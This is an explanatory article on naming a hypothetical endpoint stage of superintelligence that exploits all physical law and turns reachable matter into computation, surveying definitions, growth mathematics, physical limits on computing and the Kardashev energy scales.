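# Names for the final stage of superintelligence, when physical law is fully exploited and matter is turned into computation

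## The stage to be named and what a name has to settle

The endpoint stage is a hypothetical point in the far future when an artificial intelligence (AI) has learned to use everything the laws of physics allow and has turned all the matter it can reach into computing hardware. That matter would include asteroids, planets and perhaps stars. Nobody knows whether anything will ever get that far, and "endpoint stage" is a plain description, not an established term. Writers on the far future have coined many names for related ideas, which are easy to confuse because some refer to energy, some to hardware, and others to skill or intelligence.

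A bit is the information needed to choose between two possibilities, such as 0 and 1, so *n* bits pick out one possibility from 2ⁿ. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A superintelligence is an intellect far beyond human ability in almost every field. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems.

An operation is one elementary step of a computation, but sources differ on what counts as a step and how many steps a job requires. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) estimated the human brain's computing power at roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, about 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. He compared this with an estimate of 10¹⁴ by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who started from the computing a robot needs to detect edges as the retina does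 and scaled it up to the whole brain. Bostrom attributes the thousandfold gap to redundancy. The higher estimate assumes that the brain has none, so a computer must simulate every neuron individually, while the lower one assumes that a computation with fewer operations can do the work of a whole group of neurons. Any figure in operations per second therefore needs a note defining an operation and stating the estimate's assumptions.

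### Two conditions, either of which can hold alone

The description of the final stage combines two conditions. The law condition is that the AI knows and exploits all useful physical law, so that no better chip, engine or material remains to be invented. The matter condition is that all the matter within reach computes.

Suppose an AI has worked out all the physics that matters and could build the best computer nature permits. It runs on a modest amount of hardware in orbit around the Sun, which is enough for its goals, and it leaves Jupiter alone, perhaps at its designers' request or because of its own preferences. This AI meets the law condition but not the matter condition. Taking Jupiter apart would give it more hardware but no new knowledge of physics.

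Suppose that self-copying factories spread through the galaxy and turn every planet and dust cloud into computers about as good as an office PC of 2026, and nobody ever improves the design. Everything within the factories' reach eventually computes, so the matter condition holds, but the law condition fails badly because the same atoms could compute far more in a better arrangement.

The word "useful" means that an AI could meet the law condition without knowing facts that make no difference to anything it might build. "Reach" depends partly on skill, since faster probes get to more places. The mediocre galaxy is therefore full only relative to what its machines could reach, and a better engineer could have reached further.

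No settled term seems to cover both the full exploitation of physical law and the conversion of matter into computation. Technological maturity, meaning capabilities close to the maximum that anyone could feasibly attain, comes close to the first. A Jupiter brain, a computer the size of a giant planet, would be a large but partial case of the second. Kardashev types rank civilizations by how much energy they use, regardless of what they use it for.

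Current AI terminology does not fill the gap either. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the usual sequence, which runs from narrow AI through artificial general intelligence (AGI, able to do almost any intellectual task a human can) and ends with artificial superintelligence (ASI), which surpasses humans in virtually all domains. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, adds a level above ASI called Universal AI and describes it as the endpoint of a continuum of intelligence. But the report defines Universal AI by how well an agent performs across tasks, and that definition does not depend on whether machines ever turn planets or other matter into computation.

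### Growth with a ceiling and growth without one

Calling something an endpoint presupposes that there is an end. Growth is bounded if there is some finite level it can never pass, and that level is its ceiling. Growth is unbounded if it eventually passes every finite level, however high. Two sums from elementary mathematics show how alike these can look from the inside. Here is the first:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

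Each term is half the one before, and each covers exactly half of the distance that remains to 2. After *n* terms the total is 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which makes 1.75 after three terms and about 1.998 after ten. The total rises for ever and never gets to 2. The second sum looks hardly different:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

These terms also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. Grouping the terms shows why. The pair 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/4 + 1/4, which is 1/2. The next four terms, 1/5 to 1/8, are each at least 1/8, so together they also add more than 1/2. So do the next eight, and the sixteen after those. Every doubling of the number of terms adds at least another half, so after 2ᵏ terms the total is at least 1 + *k*/2, and it eventually passes any number. It grows slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 1.5 × 10⁴³ to pass 100.

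After three terms the totals are 1.75 and about 1.83. Someone who saw only those totals could not tell which sum has a ceiling. Knowing that each term adds something, but less than the one before, would not help, since that is true of both sums. The same problem arises with a run of AI systems, each better than the last. The record alone does not show whether there is a ceiling, so an argument for one has to come from elsewhere, such as physics or the theory of computation.

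A limit on the speed of growth also differs from a ceiling. Bostrom points out that a civilization spreading through space no faster than light can expand its volume at most in proportion to the cube of the time elapsed. He concludes that computing power cannot keep growing exponentially forever unless someone finds new physics. It could still grow past every finite level, as *t*³ does, provided the civilization never runs out of matter and energy to absorb. He also cites the Bekenstein bound, which is a ceiling, but only on the information that a given volume can hold with a given amount of energy.

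At the other extreme, some unbounded growth passes every finite level before a fixed date. The quantity 1/(1 − *t*) is 10 when *t* is 0.9 and 100 when *t* is 0.99, and it has no finite value when *t* reaches 1. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth and the moment of blow-up a singularity. Even growth that is faster than exponential need not lead to a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. Genewein and colleagues expect various kinds of friction to slow hyperbolic growth in real systems long before the blow-up and bend the curve into an S, which is bounded growth.

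### Why "superintelligence" cannot name an endpoint

Superintelligence is the wrong word for the endpoint stage because it names a threshold, while an endpoint name has to pick out a maximum or a limit. Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, including science, social skills and wisdom. Every system past that threshold qualifies, however far past it is, so the word doesn't indicate how intelligent a system can get.

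Bostrom acknowledged that his definition leaves open whether the superintelligence is a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it is conscious. Cultured brain tissue that outthought every living scientist would qualify, even if the solar system were still in its natural state and most of physics were still unknown.

Later writers have raised the threshold for superintelligence. Bostrom compared the machine with the best individual brains. He refused to count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do many things badly, such as holding a real-time conversation. Genewein and colleagues compare the machine with such groups. Their ASI must at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.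 They also restrict the experts to the technology of 2010. Without some such restriction, the threshold would rise whenever human tools improved, and in the extreme case the humans could build an ASI and have it do the work. The restriction is sensible, but it also shows how firmly the word "superintelligence" is tied to human ability at a particular date.

Wherever the threshold for superintelligence is set, a system could exceed it. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warns of "superintelligence that is 1000x smarter" than humans. The multiplier would be pointless if the word already meant the maximum. Genewein and colleagues add that progress far beyond human level would not ensure that an ASI could reshape matter at will with nanobots or build a Dyson sphere, a structure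 around a star that captures its light. Superintelligence therefore guarantees neither the law condition nor the matter condition.

The threshold of superintelligence and the limits of physics need separate names. Critics of the idea that an intelligence explosion would carry AI from one to the other within a few years think AI might pass the best humans and then level off far below what physics allows, and they could not state this view if one word covered both stages. A single word would be enough if the change were that fast, since the two would be one event on a cosmic timescale, but that prediction is contested. Calling the final stage "maximal superintelligence" doesn't help much, because "maximal" still needs a definition.

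### The American federal usage of 2026

Since September 2026 the word has also had an official meaning in the United States, which requires far less capability. President Trump's executive order of September 29, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, the instruction covers correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents from then on, and leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts unchanged.

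The order reuses federal law's existing definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. That includes a program that suggests films. The definition doesn't compare systems with human ability, so the federal term has lost even that threshold. The order's rationale, as Giella quotes it, is that today's systems "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". This claim is about how impressive the technology has become and doesn't affect which systems the term covers.

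The definition may change. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence. Meanwhile, a government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, presents earlier orders from July and November 2025 as orders on Super Intelligence, including one that speeds up permits for data centers.

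Usage is still mixed. Giella found a State Department page that announces an effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a large language model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence", which is the older meaning. In an American document from late 2026, the term may therefore mean a film recommender or a machine that outthinks whole research fields. The two-word spelling with capitals is a fair clue to the federal sense.

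### What to ask of a name

A name for the final stage is useful only if it is clear what quantity it measures, whether that quantity has a ceiling, whether anything could reach the ceiling or only approach it, and whether the name implies a mind.

The choice of quantity can determine whether intelligence appears to have a ceiling. A test score cannot go above 100 percent, but the same results can be restated as the number of right answers for each wrong one, which has no upper limit. On that scale, 90 percent becomes 9, 99 percent becomes 99, and 99.9 percent becomes 999. Similarly, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reports that whether intelligence grows faster than exponentially often depends on how one measures it, although whether it heads for a singularity depends on this much less. Two writers who disagree about whether intelligence has a limit may just be using different scales.

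Even where there is a ceiling, it may not be attainable. Genewein and colleagues stress that Universal AI is incomputable, meaning that no computer program can carry it out exactly. Real systems can only approximate it from below, much as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... approaches 2, so a stage defined by perfect intelligence could get closer but never arrive. A stage defined by converted matter could arrive if the reachable matter is finite, because machines could in principle finish converting it.

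The last question is whether the name implies a mind. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires an intellect but not consciousness, so even a name that implies something that thinks need not imply something that feels. Names for hardware imply neither. The galaxy of office PCs could compute digits of pi forever without running any program that anyone would call intelligent.

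## Physical limits on computation

An AI that met the law condition would run on the best hardware that physics permits, and physicists have tried to work out how good that hardware could be. Physics limits how many bits a computer can erase with a given amount of energy, how fast it can run, how much it can store and how quickly its parts can exchange signals. These limits come from different branches of physics and rest on different assumptions, so a machine can be at one limit and far from another.

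The formulas use four constants of nature: Planck's constant *h* (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds), Boltzmann's constant *k* (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), the speed of light *c* (3.00 × 10⁸ meters per second) and the gravitational constant *G*. The symbol ħ stands for *h*/2π.

Most of these limits cap a ratio, such as erasures per joule or operations per second per kilogram. They allow the total amount of computing to keep growing as long as more energy, matter or time is available.

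### The Landauer limit on erasing bits

The Landauer limit is the least energy it takes to erase one bit at a temperature *T*, measured in kelvins:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Erasing one bit of information at 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, according to *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2018). At this limit, one joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a meter, could erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

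Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published the argument in 1961. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible earlier states lead to the same later one. The microscopic laws of physics never merge states like this, because the exact state of every particle determines the state a moment earlier. The difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must therefore remain, either in another part of the computer's memory or in the random motion of molecules. In the second case, the entropy of the surroundings, a measure of their microscopic disorder, rises by at least *k* ln 2. At temperature *T*, this usually means at least *kT* ln 2 of heat.

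Landauer's IBM colleague Charles Bennett, in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, points out that the entropy could disorder the arrangement of things in the environment instead of leaving as heat. He gives most credit to the objection by the philosophers John Earman and John Norton that the principle is not independent of the second law of thermodynamics. Bennett agrees that it is in a sense a restatement of that law. This makes the limit harder to escape, because a machine that beat it would also break the second law. *The ultimate physical limits to reversibility* (2016) cites an experimental test that Antoine Bérut and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2012. *On Landauer's principle and bound for infinite systems* (2017) reports that experiments have confirmed the principle's predictions.

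Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a modern transistor turns about 10⁻¹⁶ joules into heat at each irreversible operation, some 35,000 times the physical minimum at room temperature. The minimum falls with the temperature of the surroundings, and at 3 K, close to the temperature of deep space, it is a hundred times lower.

### How energy limits speed

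The physicists Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved a limit on how fast anything can change. Two quantum states are orthogonal if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. A system whose average energy is *E*, counted from its lowest possible energy, needs at least *h*/4*E* seconds to move from one state to an orthogonal one. The number of such changes per second is therefore at most:

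4*E*/*h*

An isolated system with an average energy of one joule can make at most 6 × 10³³ changes per second from one distinguishable state to another. A quantum state is a mixture of components with definite energies, and each component cycles at a rate proportional to its energy. The system becomes fully distinguishable from its starting state only when the components are far enough out of step to cancel, which takes longer when their energies are low. An older bound used the spread of the energies, but a system with a modest average energy can have an enormous spread, so that bound left open the possibility of unlimited speed at a fixed average energy. Margolus and Levitin ruled that out for isolated systems.

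The rate of 4*E*/*h* applies to a system that flips back and forth between two states. For a long sequence of different states, the maximum is half that, 2*E*/*h*. Margolus and Levitin therefore put the gain from an extra joule at about 3 × 10³³ operations per second, while *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, gives 6 × 10³³. Dividing the work among many processors does not raise the total. If a thousand logic gates share the energy equally, each runs a thousand times slower.

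Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. He combined Einstein's *E* = *mc*² with the uncertainty principle and conjectured that no computer of mass *m* could process more than about *mc*²/*h* bits per second, or roughly 10⁴⁷ per gram. Critics later objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle, which limits how fast a system changes, not how fast someone can measure its energy. Even so, his result is fairly close to the Margolus–Levitin limit, at a quarter of its value for the same mass.

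Bremermann's limit rises with mass, but *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (2009) argues that gravity limits the speed of a serial processor, which does one step at a time. Each step takes at least *h*/*mc*², which shrinks as the mass grows. It also takes at least as long as light needs to cross the machine, and a heavier machine must be larger to avoid collapsing into a black hole. The two times are equal at a mass of about 55 micrograms, where the rate peaks at around 10⁴³ bits per second. Adding more mass can provide more processors but can't make a single processor faster.

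Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, raises a more serious challenge to reading the Margolus–Levitin theorem as a limit on computing. He noticed that a quantum computer does not have to reach an orthogonal state at every step, and designed a machine with a built-in clock that is in a broad superposition of many steps at once. As this superposition moves along the clock, the machine carries out any number of logic gates while the whole system passes through only about three orthogonal states. The number of gates per second per joule can therefore be arbitrarily large.

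Jordan doubts that this permits unlimited speed in the real universe. A limit on how densely a machine can pack its quantum bits, together with the speed of light, would restore a maximum speed. Nobody knows whether his design could tolerate noise. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) accepts his conclusion that energy alone does not determine computing speed. The theorem still holds for physical change, but 4*E*/*h* limits computing speed only for machines that complete a distinguishable change with each operation. Even those machines would fall slightly short in practice, because a quantum bit with any randomness in its state can never reach the bound, according to *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025).

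### Storage and the speed of light

For a system with total energy *E* that fits inside a sphere of radius *R*, the Bekenstein bound puts the number of bits at no more than:

2π*ER* / (ħ*c* ln 2)

Jacob Bekenstein explains in *How does the entropy/information bound work?* that he derived the bound in 1981 from a thought experiment about black holes. Suppose someone lowers an object to the edge of a black hole and drops it in with as little energy as possible. The object's entropy disappears from the outside world. The black hole's own entropy, which is proportional to its surface area, grows by an amount that depends on the object's energy and size. If the object could hold more entropy than the bound allows, total entropy would fall, violating the second law of thermodynamics.

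The bound applies to an isolated system whose own gravity is weak, and the system must be complete, including any container. The physicist Don Page imagined a sphere divided by metal partitions into *n* thin shells, with a single photon in one of them. Adding shells gives the photon more places to be, so the entropy grows with *n* while the photon's energy stays about the same, and enough shells would seem to break the bound. Bekenstein replied that Page had left out the partitions. To keep the photon in its shell, they must contain charged particles, and the mass of those particles raises the permitted entropy much faster than the extra shells raise the actual entropy. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) confirms that there are many counterexamples if one counts only the fields inside a container, and that Bekenstein generally meant the energy of the whole system.

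Physicists still disagree about what the Bekenstein bound limits. It is popularly read as a fundamental limit on the information that matter can carry, but *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (Hayden and Wang, 2023) calls this reading "folklore rather than established fact". Horacio Casini proved a version of the bound, but it concerns how well an observer in a region can tell a state from empty space. Hayden and Wang studied messages sent by someone with access to all of space to someone with access to only part of it. Ordinary bits and quantum bits obeyed the bound. Zero-bits, a weaker resource useful for checking whether two quantum states match, obeyed it only when the sender was also restricted. The bound seems to hold for ordinary memory, but it may not cover every use of quantum information.

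A second storage limit, the holographic bound, is proportional to a region's surface area and does not depend on its energy. It applies to strongly gravitating systems too, but it is much looser than the first limit for ordinary objects.

The speed of light limits how soon one part of a computer can respond to another. Light travels about 30 centimeters in a nanosecond. Takahashi compares this limit to that of the human brain, which takes about a tenth of a second to respond because of its size and the speed of its nerve signals. An AI spread over a larger region would react more slowly as a whole, however fast its parts were. In a planet-sized computer, the delay becomes a serious design problem.

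### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

The best-known attempt to combine these limits is Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). He imagined an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter. To calculate its speed, he assumed that all its mass was available as energy for logic. A kilogram is equivalent to 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules, so 4*E*/*h* gives 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. An operation is a simple logic step, such as turning a 0 into a 1.

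The Bekenstein bound would permit about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits of memory in a one-liter sphere of that mass. Lloyd more realistically counted the distinct states the energy could take if it filled the liter as radiation, and got about 2 × 10³¹ bits. The radiation would be at nearly 600 million kelvins, so the laptop's memory would resemble "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang". Each bit could flip about 10¹⁹ times a second. Because that is billions of flips in the time light takes to cross the machine, the laptop could work well only on problems that split into many independent parts.

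Lloyd concluded that the laptop would have to run below its maximum speed because of errors. It would have to get rid of them by radiating them through its surface, and he calculated that at full speed it would overheat unless fewer than about one operation in 10¹⁰ went wrong. Even at that error rate, it would need a power throughput of 4.04 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

He also estimated the speed of a one-kilogram computer whose matter stays solid. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If most of them stored a bit and ordinary electromagnetic forces did the logic, at up to 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, the total would be around 10⁴⁰ operations per second. This is ten orders of magnitude below the famous figure of about 10⁵⁰, but it is probably a better guide to what an engineer could build because it does not require controlling an explosion.

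Lloyd then considered squeezing the kilogram into a black hole with a radius of about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ meters. The speed would not change, because the energy is the same, but the memory would shrink to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits. Signals would cross the machine in about the time a bit takes to flip, which would suit problems that need one long chain of steps. *The Search for Technosignatures* gives the one-kilogram laptop a memory of 10¹⁷ bits, which is close to the black-hole figure and far below the figure for a one-liter laptop.

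A one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most 10³² operations, and the answer would have to come out in its radiation. Reilly and Lloyd have since found that error correction is also a problem. A black hole performs vastly more operations over its life than it can store bits, so it has no room to record its errors unless they are extremely rare, which for one kilogram means fewer than about one in 10¹⁵ operations. They say correcting the errors appears to be physically intractable even for very small black holes.

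### The observable universe so far

Two years later Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, made the same kind of estimate for everything within the cosmic horizon, which is the boundary of what anyone on Earth could have received information about. If the universe has density ρ and age *t*, the region has a volume of about (*ct*)³ and contains an energy of about ρ*c*² × (*ct*)³. Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by the age gives the total:

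operations ≈ ρ*c*⁵*t*⁴/ħ

A density of 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic meter and an age of 10¹⁰ years give about 10¹²⁰ operations. Lloyd deliberately ignored factors such as 2π, so the exponent could be off by one or so. He estimated that all human-made computers up to that time had performed no more than about 10³¹ operations. To estimate memory, he imagined turning all the matter into radiation, as with the laptop, and found about 10⁹⁰ bits. Including information that gravity might store would raise this to 10¹²⁰ bits.

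Lloyd offers three interpretations of his numbers. They are the most computing that all the matter in the universe could have done since the Big Bang, the least that a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe, and, if one regards the universe as a computer, the amount it has actually done. He considers the third controversial. Only the first is directly relevant to the endpoint stage, and it concerns the past. How much an AI could compute from now on depends on how the universe expands.

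### Why one kilogram appears to beat the Sun

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Dividing that by the Landauer limit at 300 K gives about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bit erasures per second. Lloyd's hypothetical one-kilogram laptop would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, about 4,000 times the solar figure. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts bit erasures and the other counts operations.

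The Landauer limit applies to the energy a computer turns into heat, while the Margolus–Levitin limit applies to the energy it contains. At 300 K, a joule can erase up to 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, after which it is no longer useful energy. Lloyd stresses that flipping a bit requires energy but need not waste any, so the same joule can be used again. In an ideal machine, a joule could support 6 × 10³³ operations per second for as long as the machine kept it. The figure for the Sun is based on the energy it gives off over time, and the figure for the kilogram is based on the energy it contains.

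If the kilogram had to erase a bit at every operation, with surroundings at 300 K, it would need 1.6 × 10³⁰ watts, about the output of 4,000 Suns. Converting its entire mass to energy would supply that power for less than a ten-trillionth of a second.

"The physical limit of computation" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify which resource is scarce and what counts as a step. If power is scarce, the best computer is cold and erases as little as possible. If mass is scarce, it is Lloyd's fireball. For the case where space is scarce, *Physical limits on information processing* derives a ceiling for a device of a given size from the fact that too much energy in one place collapses into a black hole. By that reasoning, a one-liter sphere could hold up to seven times the mass of the Earth and perform around 10⁷⁶ operations per second. An AI that had mastered all of physics would still have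 to choose among these designs, so the law condition does not pick out a single best machine.

It is also unclear what counts as an "operation". *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* suggests that energy might be exactly the rate of raw physical computing, given a suitable definition of "amount of computing". Much of that computing would still be useless. Lloyd remarks that most of the universe is "computing" only its own motion.

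### Reversible computing

A computer can avoid the Landauer limit by never erasing information. John von Neumann thought that every logical operation must dissipate about *kT* of energy. Landauer showed that this applies only to irreversible operations, whose inputs cannot be worked out from their outputs. NOT is reversible because its input is always the opposite of its output, but AND is irreversible because three of the four possible pairs of inputs give an output of 0.

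The Toffoli gate avoids this by keeping its inputs. It takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two, and running the gate a second time restores the original bits. Toffoli gates alone can perform any digital computation.

A reversible computer accumulates leftover bits, and erasing them would dissipate the energy it saves. Bennett found a solution in 1973. The computer calculates the answer while keeping all the intermediate results, then copies the answer onto blank memory. It then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the intermediate results to zeros without erasing them and leaves only the input and the answer. Bennett says that this need not take much more time or memory than the original program.

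He describes several ways to build such a machine. In a ballistic computer, such as one that uses colliding balls as bits, the parts coast through the calculation at a steady speed and lose no energy if nothing outside disturbs them. In a Brownian computer, random thermal motion moves the parts and a weak force nudges them forward. The energy lost per step is proportional to that force, so the loss approaches zero only as the speed does. Some machinery in living cells, such as the enzymes that copy DNA into RNA, is nearly reversible in this way.

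A reversible computer is still subject to the other limits. It has to change from one state to another, so its energy limits its speed just as much as it would any other computer's. It also needs room for its bits, and its signals can't travel faster than light.

Reversible computing does not escape Landauer's limit entirely, because real machines make mistakes. Reilly and Lloyd point out that correcting an error means discarding the information about what went wrong. If a fraction ε of operations fail, each operation adds about ε log(1/ε) bits of entropy, which the computer must either store or expel using at least the Landauer energy per bit. With one error in 10¹⁰ operations, that is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ bits per operation, so the minimum energy is some 300 million times lower than if every operation erased a bit. More reliable hardware would lower it further. The Landauer limit therefore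 caps the number of erasures per joule, but there is no known cap on operations per joule.

### How much room is left above present AI

The most direct attempt to measure the distance between present AI and these limits comes from the research organization Forethought. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, measure it in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If new software gets the same result from a tenth of the computing, effective compute has risen by one order of magnitude. They estimate the room for growth from each source separately:

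| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 13 | 13 |
| Better chip technology | about 6 | 19 |
| More chips, with solar power collected on Earth | about 5 | 24 |
| More chips, with all the Sun's output | about 9 more | 33 |

The chip technology figure comes from the Landauer limit. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on numbers that may have fractional parts. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result loses 8 bits. Adding a little more for intermediate steps gives about 10 erasures per FLOP. At 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, a perfect irreversible chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Chips in early 2025 managed about 10¹³, so the gap is roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude. Improvements to the present kind of chip are expected to close about 2 of these. Takahashi would allow up to *N* log *N* erasures for numbers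 of *N* bits, or 24 for 8-bit numbers. That would reduce the gap by less than half an order of magnitude, so this part of the estimate is fairly robust. Reversible computing could widen the gap.

The chip production figure is based on available energy. AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, and the figure is based on the assumption that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures, which brings the combined increase to a factor of 300,000. Collecting all the Sun's output in space would multiply that by another billion.

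The software figure is much weaker. Davidson and colleagues started from their estimate that a human brain uses 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime of learning. They guessed that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming that the jump from GPT-4 would match the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If a computation in GPT-6 is as useful as one in a brain, the brain learns with five orders of magnitude less computing. They then added 4 to 12 more because the brain is itself far from ideal. For example, people spend little of their lives in focused study, and evolution searches blindly. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13. This calculation uses no physical law, so the largest item in a list of physical limits is a judgment about how inefficient brains are.

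The authors call their work a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They count only the efficiency of training, so other software gains could raise the total. They also leave out human constraints and warn that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before AI nears any physical limit. They measure from early 2025, so later progress has already achieved some of the possible gains.

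An increase of all 33 orders of magnitude would still leave AI far below Lloyd's numbers. At 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, the Sun's entire output would support about 10⁴⁶ FLOP per second. Each FLOP takes many simple logic steps, but too few to close the gap with the 5 × 10⁵⁰ steps per second that Lloyd calculated for one kilogram. "Effective physical limits" means the limits for irreversible computers at room temperature in one solar system. An AI at the endpoint stage might not be bound by any of those restrictions.

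### What undiscovered physics could change

Every number above assumes that the physics behind it is correct, but the endpoint stage includes physics that nobody has discovered yet. In *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, Beenakker (2007) argues that this matters less than it seems to, because known physics already restricts what future physics could allow. The speed of light comes from relativity, the Landauer limit from statistical mechanics and the Margolus–Levitin limit from quantum mechanics. He writes that "no amount of human ingenuity can produce a faster machine" once a computer reaches the limits these theories set.

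That is persuasive for discoveries that fit within those theories. A new particle or force that obeyed quantum mechanics would also obey the Margolus–Levitin theorem. A new source of energy would give a computer more joules but would not change the maximum rate of operations per joule. Lloyd's estimate of memory does depend on the number of kinds of particle, but only weakly, since ten thousand times as many kinds would increase it tenfold.

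The limits that involve gravity are less settled because there is no complete theory of gravity at the quantum scale. Lloyd says repeatedly that his black-hole results and his count of gravitational bits must wait for one. Such a theory could change the limits greatly, since the estimate for the universe is 10⁹⁰ bits without gravitational bits and 10¹²⁰ with them.

A discovery that overturned one of the basic theories would have the largest effect. Faster-than-light signals would remove the limit on communication, and microscopic laws that merged two states into one would undermine Landauer's argument. There is no good evidence for either, but Beenakker's reasoning cannot rule them out because it takes the present theories as fixed. He mentions that quantum physics allows an object to be in two places at once, which a 19th-century scientist might have dismissed as magic. New physics could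 also add unknown constraints, so the true limits might be lower than the calculated ones.

Some supposed limits on computation have been disproved without any new physics. A closer analysis of thermodynamics showed that not every operation must dissipate the minimum energy von Neumann supposed, and Jordan used only standard quantum mechanics to show that energy alone does not limit computing speed.

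## Scales that rank civilizations by energy, information and fineness of control

Most physical limits on computing are per joule or per kilogram, so an AI's total computing also depends on how much energy and matter it controls. The Kardashev scale, the best-known ranking of hypothetical civilizations, ranks them by how much energy they use. Other scales rank them by how much information they hold or by how small a structure they can manipulate. The Kardashev scale began as a tool for radio astronomers, but "Kardashev II" has recently become a name for a distant goal of AI.

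### Kardashev's three types

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev published *Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, which sorted civilizations by the energy they use per second. He wanted to know which ones could send radio signals that astronomers on Earth might detect, and a signal's range depends on the transmitter's power. Type I uses about 4 × 10¹² watts, humanity's consumption at the time. Type II uses about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, the output of a star like the Sun. Type III uses about 4 × 10³⁷ watts, the output of a galaxy.

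Kardashev calculated that if humanity's energy consumption rose by 1 percent a year, it would match the Sun's output in 3,200 years and the galaxy's in 5,800. The philosopher Clément Vidal (2011), in *Black Holes*, gives the dates as 5164 and 7764. The second date cannot be right if nothing travels faster than light, because humanity would have only 2,600 years to spread from one star to the whole galaxy, which light takes about 100,000 years to cross.

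The types do make sense for signals. Kardashev estimated that all of humanity's publications came to about 10¹⁴ bits, which a channel of 10⁹ bits per second could transmit in a little over a day. Broadcasting in every direction to reach listeners 50,000 light-years away who use a 100-meter dish would take about 10¹⁸ watts, some 50,000 times humanity's present consumption. Universe Today reports that Kardashev thought astronomers were extremely unlikely to detect a Type I civilization, while Types II and III could send a great deal of information over vast distances. With a narrow beam, however, ten megawatts would be enough to reach a listener 1,000 light-years away if both sides had 300-meter antennas.

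The meaning of Type I has since shifted. Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) quotes the original definition, a technological level "close to the level presently attained on the earth". By that definition, humanity was already Type I in 1964. Later writers moved the threshold to about 10¹⁶ watts, or to all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, which is some 40,000 times Kardashev's original level. The common remark that humanity has not yet reached Type I is true only under these later definitions. The article criticizes writers for reading their own preoccupations into the types without checking what Kardashev wrote.

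### Sagan's formula

The gaps between Kardashev's types are so wide that a civilization could grow a billionfold without changing type. In 1973 the American astronomer Carl Sagan proposed decimal types, with Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts and Type 1.1 at 10¹⁷. Later writers turned his examples into a formula that usually carries his name. For a power of *P* watts, it is:

*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10

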